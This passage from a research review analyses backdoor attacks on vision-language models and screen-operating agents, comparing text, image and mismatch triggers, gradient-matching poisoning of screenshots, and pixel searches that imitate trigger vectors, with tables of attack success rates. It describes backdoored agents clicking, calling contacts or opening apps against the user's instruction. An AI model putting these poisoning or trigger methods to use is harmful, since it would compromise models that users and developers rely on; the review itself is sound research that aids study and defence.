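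*BackdoorVLM* used a patch of the same nominal size, but its attack failed with 200 poisoned examples. Its patch was random noise and appeared at random positions, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues always put theirs in the upper left corner. A fixed position should produce more consistent image tokens, which would make the trigger easier to learn. Position made little difference in TrojVLM, but that attack used a much higher poisoning rate. The two experiments at 1% also differ in the variety of training tasks and in which parts of the model were trained, among other things, so position may not be the main reason for the different results.

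The low-rate results also look noisy. An invisible pattern computed separately for each image succeeded 57% of the time at 1% poisoning but 37% at 10%, and the comparison does not list false trigger rates. Even so, the patch result makes it hard to argue that text and image triggers differ in principle. For fixed-text behaviours such as refusal, the gap seems to depend on the amount of data and the details of the attack. A deeper limit is more plausible for perceptual hijack, where the patch lagged even at 5% poisoning, though training the encoder or using LoRA removed most of that gap too.

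### When a word and a patch are trained together

Bimodal triggers, which combine text and an image, did almost as well as text triggers in *BackdoorVLM*, with more than 99% success for refusals, injection and jailbreaks. But the model seems to have relied mostly on the text. When the benchmark tested the two parts separately, the text alone worked nearly as often as the pair, and the image alone almost never worked.

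A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let $T$ be 1 when the trigger word is present and 0 otherwise, and let $I$ be the same for the patch. Suppose the probability of the target behaviour is

$$p = \sigma(w_T s_T T + w_I s_I I - b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $s_T$ and $s_I$ are the strengths of the two signals inside the model, $w_T$ and $w_I$ are weights that the model learns, and $b$ is a fixed threshold that prevents the behaviour on clean inputs. Each poisoned example contains both parts, and changes the weights in proportion to

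$$\Delta w_T \propto (1-p)\,s_T, \qquad \Delta w_I \propto (1-p)\,s_I$$

The stronger signal gains weight faster and adds more to the score per unit of weight. If both weights start at zero, the signals' contributions to the score are in the ratio $s_T^2 : s_I^2$, so a patch signal one third as strong as the word's contributes one ninth as much. With contributions of 9 and 1 and a threshold of 5, the word alone gives a probability of 98%, the patch alone 2%, and the two together 99%. Learning also slows to a halt as $p$ approaches 1, because the word already predicts the target and almost no error remains to increase the patch's weight.

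This fits the benchmark's longer training runs. After five passes over the training data at 1% poisoning, the patch was effective for text-related behaviours if it had been the only trigger in training. If it had been paired with a word, the patch alone still had a success rate near zero.

If the model relies on the word because it is a sufficient clue, an attacker can force the model to use the patch as well by making the word insufficient. *BackdoorVLM* tried this by adding counterexamples that contained only the word or only the patch and had normal answers. Each cell below gives the attack success rates for refusals at 1% poisoning with the word alone, the patch alone and both. The optimised pair is the benchmark's version of VL-Trojan.

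| Model and trigger pair | Without counterexamples | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, plain pair | 100 / 0 / 100 | 79.1 / 0 / 81.7 |
| LLaVA, optimised pair | 100 / 0 / 100 | 9.3 / 0 / 98.8 |
| Qwen, plain pair | 99.8 / 0 / 100 | 9.8 / 0 / 93.6 |
| Qwen, optimised pair | 100 / 0 / 100 | 5.8 / 0 / 98.4 |

*BackdoorVLM* interprets the right-hand column as showing that text still dominates, since the word alone works more often than the patch alone. But in three of the four rows, the model now needs both. On Qwen, adding the plain patch to the word raises the success rate from 9.8% to 93.6%, even though the same kind of patch reached only 5.2% as the sole trigger at the same poisoning rate. The model can evidently detect the patch, and had ignored it because it didn't need it. LLaVA learned to use the optimised patch but not the plain one. For other behaviours, the counterexamples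 often weakened the attack. On LLaVA, for example, the plain pair's success rate for jailbreaks fell from 99.9% to 24.0%.

When a backdoor pairs a text trigger with an image trigger, the text does not always have the larger effect. In the original VL-Trojan experiments, the image trigger was fitted to the victim's own encoder and accounted for nearly all of the pair's effect. The experiments also kept the language model frozen during training. Both choices favour the image, so the dominant trigger may be whichever one the trainable layers can learn most easily.

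### The same collapse in an image editor

In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The model, InstructPix2Pix, edits a photograph according to a written instruction. They paired a word with a white box, a pair of glasses or a stop sign in the image, and trained the model to produce a fixed target picture when the triggers were present.

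To measure how much each trigger contributes, they compare the output with the target picture and with the normal output. For a set of active triggers $S$, the score is

$$v(S) = \cos(z_S, z_{\text{target}}) - \cos(z_S, z_{\text{normal}})$$

where each $z$ is a vector that represents the content of a picture and $\cos$ measures how similar two such vectors are. The image trigger's contribution is its average effect when added to a clean input and to an input that already contains the word:

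$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\big[v(\{I\})-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{I,T\})-v(\{T\})\big]$$

The text trigger's contribution is defined in the same way. Across 18 combinations of trigger pair, poisoning method and poisoning rate, the text trigger's contribution ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, and the image trigger's from 0.004 to 0.14.

Wang and colleagues also measure the interaction, which is the effect of both triggers together minus the sum of their separate effects. It was negative in every case, which they describe as redundancy or interference. We can tell which by calculating the effect of each trigger alone, which equals its contribution ($\phi_I$ for the image) minus half the interaction. When the image trigger was the glasses and 5% of examples contained both triggers, the contributions were 0.106 for the glasses and 0.891 for the word, and the interaction was −0.219. The glasses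 alone therefore raised the score by 0.22, the word alone by 1.00, and both together by 1.00. This suggests redundancy, because adding the glasses did not noticeably reduce the word's effect, which was already almost as large as it could be.

The image triggers could work by themselves. When only images were poisoned in training, the triggers succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for word triggers in the equivalent text-only test. The model was using its image input, because its clean training examples required it to reproduce the input photograph.

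One result does not fit the simplified model above. Some experiments included training examples with only the image trigger, a white box, which should have kept teaching the model to respond to the box even after it had learned the trigger word. The box alone still had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that text produces stronger and more consistent training signals than images, and that the model discards fine image detail when it combines the two inputs. They did not test either explanation directly.

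### Do these models simply prefer text?

*BackdoorVLM* attributes the strength of text triggers to a general tendency of VLMs to rely on text more than images. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested for this tendency without backdoors in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*. They gave models 2,000 questions for which an image and a written passage supported different answers. The models could answer more than 95% of the questions correctly from either source alone. Given both, LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in 13.4% of the cases where it chose consistently, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so about 56% of the time.

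*BackdoorVLM* attacked these same two models, and in its results the general preference for text is a poor predictor of which triggers work. If that preference made image triggers weak, they should work better on Qwen, but the blended pattern reached only 64.3% for refusals on Qwen, compared with 97.3% on LLaVA. The whole-picture trigger was also less reliable on Qwen for refusals and perceptual hijack. In the bimodal trigger, the word dominated just as completely on both models. With only two models, these results can't rule out that the preference has some influence.

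*When Language Overrules* (2025) measured attention to text and images in the last two layers of LLaVA and Qwen. Text received 72% of the attention in LLaVA and 46% in Qwen. But Qwen had about 3,600 image tokens per question and LLaVA had 576, so an average text token still received roughly 33 times as much attention as an average image token in Qwen, and 18 times as much in LLaVA. This may give a trigger word an advantage over a patch that occupies only a few image tokens. The per-token difference is a less convincing explanation for Qwen's resistance to a blended pattern, which affects every image token.

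The preference also varies with the task and the model. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models often favoured images over text when the evidence contradicted what they had learned in training. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) tested ten models that handle text, images and audio, and found no single preferred type of input. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), blurring an image reduced a model's accuracy on the image alone only gradually, but when a text conflicted with the image, blurring shifted the model's answers sharply towards the text. All of these experiments concern which of two conflicting meanings a model follows. A nonsense word or a patch of noise has no such meaning, so a model can learn to react to it without relying more on that kind of input in general.

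In *AttackVLA* (2025), text triggers succeeded 67% of the time on average across three robot models, compared with 46% for visual triggers. But *FlowHijack* (2026) predicted that text triggers would mostly fail on a robot model that hardly reacted to changes in its instructions.

### Trigger size and control of training

Covering a larger area probably helps a trigger, and *BackdoorVLM* suggests this is why blended patterns and whole pictures work better than patches. Its maps of where the model's encoder focuses, made for two example pictures, suggest that part of a blended pattern is enough to activate the backdoor. But a large area isn't enough by itself, because the wave pattern also covers the whole image and did about as badly as the patch at 1%. The blended trigger may have done better because it was a recognisable cartoon character, which an encoder trained on the content of pictures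 is more likely to preserve than faint stripes. A large area isn't necessary either, since 30 examples were enough for the small patch in the corner.

Special training methods may not explain why attacks such as TrojVLM succeed with small patches. *BackdoorVLM* tested two other attacks that require control of the training, at 5% poisoning, and found no clear advantage over ordinary training. BadToken, which uses special losses, reached 99.9% for refusals, compared with 100% for ordinary LoRA training of the whole model, and scored lower on question answering (65.6 compared with 72.4). BadVision, which trains only the vision encoder, reached 52.7% for perceptual hijack, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training of the encoder. Better tuning might change the ranking, because the benchmark used BadVision's original training configuration but kept only the loss weights from BadToken and otherwise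 used its own settings. An attacker who controls the training can also choose a much higher poisoning rate, which may matter more than the special losses.

### How far the results generalise

*BackdoorVLM* tests two models, both with about seven billion parameters and the same basic design. Yet their results for the blended pattern differ by 33 points for refusals and 64 for injection, so two models are too few to estimate how a typical VLM would respond to an image trigger. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and both models are well behind current ones.

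Image triggers could work better or worse on larger models. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that larger models within a family relied more on images, but this preference did not predict how well image triggers worked on the two models above. Zhang, Yang and colleagues got a patch to work 100% of the time on four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer family, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. But their standard set-up poisons half of the training examples, so this result doesn't show whether newer models would learn a patch if only 1% were poisoned, which was enough for a word trigger.

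## Can a backdoor planted through text be set off by an image?

*BackdoorVLM* found that word triggers are easier to plant than image triggers. However, an attacker can usually change a picture less noticeably than a sentence. An attacker might therefore want to plant a backdoor through text and activate it with an image. In *Under the Skin*, Wang and colleagues did this on some models by using the model's weights and the original trigger to compute an altered version of each picture. On other models, the method failed on every picture. Nobody appears to have published a test of the simplest case, in which the trigger phrase is written in the picture.

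### Why an image might imitate a word

Suppose a text-only attack has trained a model to answer "Stupid" whenever "OpenAI" appears in the prompt. The language model inside the VLM receives the word as a vector, $\tau$, and has learned to respond to that vector. Image tokens enter the language model in the same input sequence as word tokens, so an image that produced a token equal to $\tau$ should have the same effect, even if the prompt doesn't contain "OpenAI".

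Wang and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis: the backdoor activates whenever the trigger's vectors occur anywhere in the sequence, regardless of which input they came from. For a trigger with a single vector, and with $E$ for the encoder and $P$ for the projector as before, this means

$$P(E(I'))_i = \tau \ \text{ for some position } i \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{target behaviour}$$

The hypothesis covers only models that process words and image tokens together through self-attention, in which each token draws information from the others in the same sequence. The argument for it is that text triggers work at many positions in a prompt, so the vector's content must matter more than its position. But those positions were all among other words, so a separate test is needed to find out whether a trigger also works among several hundred image tokens.

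The paper then proves that a suitable image exists, on the assumption that the encoder and projector can be inverted. If they could, the attacker would start from $\tau$ and calculate backwards to the pixels:

$$I' = E^{-1}\big(P^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

Real encoders don't allow this. They discard detail, so many different pictures produce nearly the same output, and the original picture can't be recovered from it. There are also vectors that no picture can produce. In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, for example, the encoder describes each patch with 1,024 numbers, and the projector expands these to the 4,096 that the language model expects. Just as two coordinates can only describe a surface within three-dimensional space, 1,024 numbers can only reach a thin slice of a 4,096-dimensional space. A given word's vector almost certainly lies outside that slice.

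An exact match is therefore unattainable in such a model, and the proof doesn't apply. A near match might still be enough, though the hypothesis includes no threshold for how near it must be. Wang and colleagues accept that inversion is impractical and search for a near match instead. They start with an ordinary picture, change its pixels in small steps that make its image tokens more like the trigger's vectors, and check after each step whether the target behaviour appears.

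The changes can be calculated from the encoder and projector alone, without working back through the much larger language model. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, this cut each step from about 233 trillion arithmetic operations to 11 trillion.

### The models and the score

Wang and colleagues tested 13 open VLMs from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They took four target behaviours and four text triggers from the text-only benchmark *BackdoorLLM*. The behaviours were refusing, insulting the user, complying with harmful requests and labelling every film review negative. The triggers were a made-up word, a company name, a combination of three terms and a short phrase at the start of the prompt. They backdoored each model separately with each of the 16 trigger-behaviour pairs, producing 208 backdoored versions.

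The poisoned training was text-only and left the vision encoder unchanged. Half of the training prompts contained the trigger, a far higher poisoning rate than the 1% in *BackdoorVLM*. The results therefore don't show whether a backdoor planted with only a few poisoned examples would carry over to images.

To compare the image with the original text trigger, the paper defines a relative improvement score. Let $a_0$ be the rate of the target behaviour without any trigger, $a_T$ the rate with the text trigger and $a_I$ the rate with the image trigger. Then

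$$\text{ReI} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a_I - a_0}{a_T - a_0} & \text{if } a_I \ge a_0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{a_I - a_0}{a_0} & \text{if } a_I < a_0 \end{cases}$$

If the target behaviour appears 5% of the time without a trigger, 85% with the text trigger and 45% with the image trigger, the score is $(45-5)/(85-5) = 0.5$. This means the image trigger raised the rate half as much as the text trigger did. A score above 1 means the image trigger raised the rate more than the text trigger did.

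The score can mislead when the numbers are small. In the same example, if the image lowered the rate from 5% to 3%, the score would be −0.4, but a rise from 5% to 7% would score only 0.025. A weak text trigger also makes the image trigger look more effective by comparison. According to the paper's introduction, the attack raised the success rate on Gemma-3 (4B) by up to 330%, which seems to refer to one backdoored version of that model. When the prompt asked that version to describe a photograph, the text trigger produced insults only 18.5% of the time and the image-side trigger 80% of the time. The increase is about 330% mainly because the text trigger had nearly stopped working. The 80% rate also came from altering the vectors inside the model, not from altering the picture.

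### Altering the vectors inside the model

Most of the paper's results come from experiments in which the model receives an ordinary picture and the experimenters overwrite some of the resulting image tokens with the trigger's own vectors. This tests the hypothesis directly, because the match is exact, but it does not show whether any picture could produce those tokens.

The first set of tests used plain black images and plain white images, with a tenth of the image tokens overwritten. With black images, the target behaviour became more common in 172 of the 208 versions and less common in 30, with no change in 6. The size of the effect varied widely. With the made-up word as trigger, refusals rose from 2% to 97.5% on Qwen-2.5-VL (3B), but only from 3.5% to 4% on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B).

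The second set used photographs from COCO with the prompt "Describe the image", and covered only refusals and insults. The detailed results are more mixed than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe the scores as consistently positive. I excluded the versions that already misbehaved on every photograph without a trigger, and two whose trigger-free rate is missing, which left 89. Overwriting a tenth of the tokens raised the rate of misbehavior in 67 of them, by 50 percentage points or more in 32. It had no effect in 20 and lowered the rate in 2.

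They also varied the number of copies of the trigger that they inserted. According to the hypothesis, one should be enough. These are the refusal rates on COCO photographs, in per cent, with the made-up word as trigger:

| Model | No trigger | Word in the prompt | One copy among the image tokens | Twenty copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 0 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen-2-VL (2B) | 0 | 100 | 88.0 | 100 |
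| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | 0 | 100 | 56.0 | 100 |
| InternVL-3 (1B) | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | 1.0 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On Gemma and Qwen, the trigger works almost as reliably among the image tokens as among the words, which supports the hypothesis. The hypothesis fails on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, where even twenty exact copies of the trigger's vector did not set off the backdoor. That model must respond to something more than the vector's presence, such as its position or the words around it.

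The result for the opening phrase supports the same conclusion. On LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, the phrase triggered both behaviours every time it was in the prompt, but never when its vectors replaced a tenth of the image tokens. The model may have learned the phrase's position at the start of the prompt, or the order of its words. Either would contradict the claim that position hardly matters.

### When any picture sets off the backdoor

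Some of these models misbehaved when given any image. One version of Qwen-2-VL (2B) insulted the user on 3% of trigger-free prompts without an image, and on 92% when a plain black image was added. Six of the eight versions of InternVL-3 (14B) had a false trigger rate of 100% on COCO photographs.

In a sense these are backdoors planted through text and set off by an image, but an attacker cannot control them, and a text-only test would have missed them. The training data contained no images, so the model was never trained to keep its behaviour unchanged when shown an ordinary photograph.

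Wang and colleagues excluded 26 of the 208 versions from their analysis because they always misbehaved, or because they answered real photographs with empty or non-English text. Excluding a version that always misbehaves is reasonable, since a trigger cannot make it misbehave more often. But the exclusions remove an eighth of the sample, specifically the versions in which a text-only backdoor did not stay hidden once pictures were involved. The scores for the remaining versions therefore overstate how cleanly text-only backdoors transfer to images.

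### Altering the pixels

An attacker who can only supply a picture has to make the encoder produce the trigger's vectors from it. Wang and colleagues tested this on eight backdoored model versions, using 100 COCO photographs for each and at most 500 steps per photograph. They compared their method with a generic search that doesn't use the original trigger and instead works back through the whole model to find any change that produces the target behaviour.

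The next table compares these results with the earlier ones for overwritten vectors. The vector column shows the percentage of cases in which the target behaviour occurred when a tenth of the tokens were overwritten. The last two columns show the number of photographs, out of 100, for which each method found a working image.

| Model and target behaviour | Overwritten vectors | Pixels that imitate the trigger | Generic pixel search |
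|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B), insults | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 (4B), refusal | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| InternVL-3 (1B), insults | 68.5 | 48 | 71 |
| InternVL-3 (2B), refusal | 89.5 | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3 (8B), refusal | 65.0 | 4 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B), insults | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B), insults | 79.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B), refusal | 83.0 | 100 | 100 |

The paper reports that the method succeeded on five of the eight versions, and the generic search on three. For two of those five, the method worked on only 4 of 100 photographs. Across all eight versions, it solved 239 of 800 cases (30%), and the generic search solved 195.

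Overwriting the vectors made Gemma-3 (4B) insult the user every time, and a single copy of the trigger was enough. But the search over pixels didn't find a photograph that worked. The language model would have responded to the right token, so the difficulty lies in finding a picture that the encoder turns into a token close enough to it. A longer or better search might succeed, since 500 steps is an arbitrary limit, but it is also possible that no picture comes close enough.

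The successes are hard to attribute to the backdoor because the paper reports no pixel test on unpoisoned models, where adversarial perturbations might also have worked. On LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B), the generic search worked on all 100 photographs without using the trigger, so imitating the trigger wasn't necessary. This model also refused to describe 16% of unaltered COCO photographs. The best evidence that imitating the trigger helps comes from InternVL-3 (2B), where it worked on 83 photographs and the generic search worked on 24. Running both searches on the original InternVL-3 (2B) would show how much of this result depends on the poisoned training.

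The attacker also needs the model's weights, the original trigger and the target behaviour. Someone who published a backdoored open model would have all three, but an outsider who only suspected a backdoor would not. The method computes a new change for every photograph, so a successful search doesn't produce a sticker or pattern that would work on other pictures. The experiments also don't show whether the altered images still work after compression or resizing.

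In one example on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the change to the photograph was almost invisible, while the generic search left visible marks. Wang and colleagues say they chose this example for its clear contrast, and that the difference was usually slight.

### Models that keep images and words apart

Some VLMs keep the image separate from the sequence of words and use extra layers, called cross-attention layers, to add information from the image to the processing of the words. The hypothesis doesn't cover these models, and Wang and colleagues suggest the design as a possible defence.

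Their preliminary test used one model, Llama-3.2-Vision (11B), with eight trigger-behaviour pairs. Inserting the trigger's vectors on the image side never produced the target behaviour at any of nine levels of replacement. But in three of the eight cases, the text trigger worked on at most 2.5% of COCO photographs, so there was hardly a backdoor to activate. In a fourth, it worked 19% of the time. The other four cases, where the text trigger worked between 71.5% and 100% of the time, support the idea that this design blocks the attack.

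A word's vector may have no effect in layers that take image features as input, though. An attacker might do better by searching for pixels that produce the target behaviour instead of trying to copy a word vector. The paper warns that attackers could adapt by targeting the cross-attention layers.

### When the trigger is a mismatch between image and text

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* also claims that a backdoor can move between text and images. Its attack, BadSem, is a data-level attack whose trigger is a contradiction between the picture and the question. In one example, a photograph shows a cat wearing a green tie. When asked what colour tie the cat is wearing, the backdoored model correctly answers "green". When asked about the tie the dog is wearing, it answers "Bomb", the attacker's chosen word, while the clean model still answers "green".

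An attacker can create such a mismatch either by changing a word in the question or by editing the picture. The paper describes separate backdoors trained with each method, for mismatched colours and for mismatched objects, on four VLMs and two collections of questions about images. With one poisoned example for every 20 clean ones, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 91% and 100%.

The models learned a mismatch much more easily than a small patch. With the same proportion of poisoned examples, a white square in a fixed corner never worked more than 3% of the time on any model. A square in random positions did better on two of them, reaching about 80% to 90% in some tests, so fixing the position did not make the patch easier to learn. A wrong object is probably easier to detect in the encoder's output than a few white pixels.

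The test of transfer swapped the two kinds of editing. Models that had learned from edited questions received edited pictures, and the other way round. These are the ranges of the ASR across the four models and both collections:

| Type of mismatch | Trained on edited questions, tested on edited pictures | Trained on edited pictures, tested on edited questions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 77–92% | 93–100% |
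| Colour | 44–90% | 40–99% |

The backdoor clearly still works after the swap, especially for objects. Every poisoned example contained both a picture and a question, and the trigger was always the contradiction between them. Training and testing differed only in which of the two the experimenters had edited, so this isn't cross-modal activation in the sense of *Under the Skin*. The result does show that the models had learned the contradiction itself and were not just reacting to traces of image editing or odd wording.

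However, the models apparently did not learn a general rule about mismatches between pictures and questions. Backdoors trained on colour mismatches responded to only 1% to 21% of object mismatches, and those trained on object mismatches responded to colour mismatches at similarly low rates.

BadSem also counts successes generously. It tries several mismatches for each picture and question, such as a red, a green and a yellow bus, and records a success if any of them works. If six independent attempts each worked 40% of the time, the reported rate would be $1 - 0.6^6$, or about 95%. The paper also defines a stricter rate that counts every attempt, but uses the generous one unless it says otherwise.

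When the picture matched the question, the false trigger rate was around 1% or less for questions about objects, but up to 6.8% for questions about colours on LLaVA. These figures don't cover users' honest mistakes, which could also set off the backdoor. The paper gives the examples of a child who calls every tablet an iPad and a colour-blind person who names the wrong colour.

### When the trigger phrase is written in the picture

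The most obvious way to carry a text trigger over to an image is to include the trigger phrase as ordinary lettering, which could appear in a screenshot or a photograph of a sign and needs no optimisation. No published experiment appears to plant a backdoor through text alone and then test this. Wang and colleagues always insert vectors or compute changes to pixels. *ImgTrojan* included a picture of a written jailbreak prompt, but as a comparison that needs no backdoor.

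A written jailbreak prompt also differs from a trigger phrase because it contains instructions that a normal model might follow, which would be a prompt injection. A made-up trigger word contains no instructions, so if a backdoored model refused to answer when the word appeared on a sign, and the original model answered normally, the backdoor would be the likely cause.

An image could plausibly set off a backdoor planted through text, because current VLMs can often read text in images. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing words in a question with pictures of the same words reduced accuracy much less than replacing them with natural images of what the words stand for. The vision encoder therefore preserves written words fairly well, at least when they name familiar concepts, as in this test. A made-up word is probably harder to read, because the model can't use the word's meaning to guess an unclear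 letter.

But reading a word in an image isn't the same as receiving it as text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) treats the two formats as non-equivalent inputs. Some of the gap between them remained even when separate character-recognition software converted the text in images back into ordinary text before it reached the models. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), seven models tested on seven benchmarks often gave different, and frequently worse, answers when the same text came as an image. The paper attributes most of the loss to a reluctance to reason about text in images, whereas *VISTA-Bench* stresses the difficulty of recognising the text.

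If the model misreads the trigger word, nothing sets off the backdoor. If it reads the word correctly but reasons less, the backdoor might still activate, since producing a fixed refusal takes no reasoning.

Even if a model reads text in images perfectly, an image may not set off the backdoor, because that also depends on which of the language model's layers the backdoor responds in. A backdoor might respond in the first few layers to the exact vector that the lookup table gives for the trigger word. Lettering in a photograph is spread over several image tokens, none of which needs to resemble that vector, and the model may recognise the word only in later layers. Such a backdoor would stay inactive even if the model could spell out the word on request. A backdoor that responds in later layers could activate, because the representations of the word in text and in an image may have become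 similar by then. Triggers based on a topic therefore seem more likely to transfer to images than a nonsense word, since a model has to combine several words before it can recognise a topic.

A trigger word in an image can also reach the language model as text. If an application extracts the text from a picture and adds it to the prompt, the model receives the original trigger, as in an ordinary text backdoor attack. A VLM that copies out the word before answering may also trigger the backdoor, because the rest of its answer is conditioned on the copied word. But the poisoned training placed the trigger in the user's prompt, so the same word may not activate the backdoor when it appears in the model's own output.

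A useful experiment would measure separately how often the model reads the trigger word in a picture and how often the backdoor activates. If a model correctly copied out the word from 90 of 100 pictures but showed the target behaviour on only 5, the backdoor would depend on receiving the trigger as text, and better image reading alone would not make it more dangerous. If the model copied out the word from only 10 pictures but showed the target behaviour on 9 of those, poor reading would be the main limit on the attack, and the risk would probably grow as VLMs get better at reading images. The experiment would also need a run on the unpoisoned model and pictures of other words, because some text-only backdoors activate on any picture.

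## How do backdoors work in agents that operate screens?

A backdoored VLM that describes pictures can only write the attacker's text, but a backdoored GUI agent can press a button, call a contact or report an unfinished task as complete. Each action has a type, such as a click, and usually a parameter, such as the coordinates of the click. An attack success rate (ASR) may require only that the type match the attacker's target, or that the parameter match too.

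A trigger can also take up a much smaller share of a screen than of a photograph. A 30-pixel-wide square patch covers 0.8% of a 336-pixel-wide square photograph, while the trigger in one attack on phone agents covers 0.05% of the screen. On a display of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, that is a square about 36 pixels wide, surrounded by text and buttons that the agent has to read.

An agent sees many screens in one task, about 15 on average in GUIOdyssey, a collection of phone tasks. An attacker may want the agent to take a wrong action on only one of them, so that the user still gets the expected result.

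### Clicking wherever the trigger is

To carry out the instruction "open the cart", an agent has to find the cart button. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, attacked this visual grounding step. An unaltered model takes a screenshot $I$ and a description $D$ and gives the coordinates $C$ of the matching element. The backdoored model does the same on clean screens. When the trigger $\delta$ is present, it gives the trigger's own location $C_\delta$, whatever the description:

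$$f(I, D) = C, \qquad f(I\oplus\delta,\, D) = C_\delta$$

The model has to detect the trigger and locate it on the screen, so the target behaviour depends on the trigger's position, unlike a fixed output such as a refusal. Text-only backdoors have no close equivalent, because a trigger word in the prompt has no position on the screen.

The attacker only alters training examples, 10% of them by default, and the trigger is a 20-pixel patch of noise. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of phone, web and desktop screens. The backdoored models pointed to the trigger on 94.1% and 94.8% of the screens that contained it, compared with 3.3% and 2.0% for the unaltered models. Accuracy on clean screens stayed within one percentage point of the original 71.0% and 79.0%.

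They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean examples of phone and web tasks, as a developer who had downloaded such a model might. These are the ASRs in per cent before and after that step, with ranges across different sets of tasks:

| Model and part poisoned | Grounding test | Phone tasks after clean fine-tuning | Web tasks after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, whole model | 94.1 | 72.5–75.0 | 90.9–94.0 |
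| 2B, vision part | 93.8 | 74.3–75.4 | 84.2–91.5 |
| 2B, language part | 77.2 | 8.8–16.8 | 14.3–53.0 |
| 7B, whole model | 94.8 | 86.0–91.4 | 97.0–98.4 |
| 7B, vision part | 95.9 | 82.5–90.7 | 97.2–98.6 |
| 7B, language part | 88.4 | 50.0–60.9 | 79.1–82.9 |

A backdoor in the vision part largely survived fine-tuning on clean data, but one in the smaller model's language part mostly faded. This fits the *BackdoorVLM* finding that training the encoder helps when the target behaviour depends on what the model sees. On clean screens, the poisoned agents' accuracy in choosing the right step was within 3.3 percentage points of the clean agents' accuracy.

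Some agents use one model to write a plan and another to find the elements it mentions. Ye and colleagues combined GPT-4o as the planner with their poisoned models. The ASR was 82% and 88% on web pages but only 39% and 42% on desktop screens. Because GPT-4o had no backdoor, the plan could be correct even when the click was wrong. Checking the plan would not reveal the attack, so a runtime detector like the one *IDEA* (2026) proposes has to examine more than the plan.

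Ye and colleagues point to the much higher resolution of the second set of desktop screens to explain the weak desktop result, since shrinking those screens distorts the trigger. In their scaling test, the attack success rate stayed high while the image was between half and twice its usual size. Unfamiliar layouts are probably not the cause, because on ScreenSpot the poisoned models went to the trigger on 97% to 98% of desktop screens, although their poisoned examples came only from phones and the web.

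VisualTrap's attacker has to put the trigger where the click should land. *IAG* (2025), an attack on visual grounding in VLMs generally, removes that restriction. A separate network takes a description of any object in the picture and generates a trigger that contains information about that object and steers the model towards it. Because the network makes a new trigger for each input, the attack is probably harder than a fixed patch to use on a changing screen.

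### Poisoning only the screenshots

VisualTrap's poisoned examples pair descriptions with the wrong coordinates, which anyone inspecting the data can find. VIBMA, the attack in *Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), avoids such mismatches by leaving every prompt and answer in the fine-tuning data unchanged. It alters only the screenshots, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. No training example pairs the trigger with the target action.

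The backdoor enters through the gradient, which determines how a training example changes the model's weights. The attacker first computes the gradient $g^*$ that a triggered screenshot paired with the target action would produce. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of $P$ ordinary examples until their average gradient points the same way:

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_P}\; 1-\cos\Big(g^{*},\ \tfrac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P} g_i(\delta_i)\Big)$$

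Here $\delta_i$ is the change to screenshot $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of that example. If the cosine is 1, training on the altered examples changes the weights in the same direction as training on the triggered one would. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights of the model that the victim will fine-tune, which the calculation requires. The calculation uses only the starting weights, so the match may weaken as training goes on.

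The attacks targeted phone versions of three older VLMs, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and VisualGLM. The triggers were a static patch, a moving pattern and a faint overlay. The next table gives results, in per cent, for four target actions on two collections of phone screens, RICO and AITW. The ranges cover the three triggers. The unaltered model behaved correctly on 98.3% of clean inputs from RICO and 93.3% of those from AITW.

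| Target action | RICO: ASR | RICO: correct when clean | AITW: ASR | AITW: correct when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the time unasked | 93–95 | 94–96 | 89–90 | 90–91 |
| Uploading a photo | 87–91 | 88–92 | 83–87 | 84–90 |
| Calling a contact against the user's instruction | 83–88 | 86–91 | 80–84 | 80–90 |
| Opening Settings when asked a question about the screen | 77–83 | 75–87 | 72–75 | 69–72 |

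With more demanding targets, the attack succeeds less often and does more damage to clean behaviour. In the last row, correct behaviour on clean AITW screens falls by more than 20 points, which a developer would probably notice. This measure counts every kind of error, so it doesn't show how many were false triggers.

Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the attack raised its success rate but reduced correct clean behaviour, although they saw no such trade-off when comparing apps and types of trigger. With the moving pattern, doubling the maximum change to the training screenshots from 8 to 16 brightness levels raised the ASR from 87% to 92% and lowered correct clean behaviour from 94% to 89%. Enlarging the trigger from 0.05% to 1% of the screen also raised the ASR to 92%, but correct clean behaviour fell to 80%.

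These tests used a poisoning rate of 20%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 80%. Cropping screenshots that contained the trigger reduced the ASR from 87% to 73%, presumably because it removed part of the trigger. Resizing reduced the ASR only to 82%, and JPEG compression to 83%.

### Triggers made from the goal and the stage of the task

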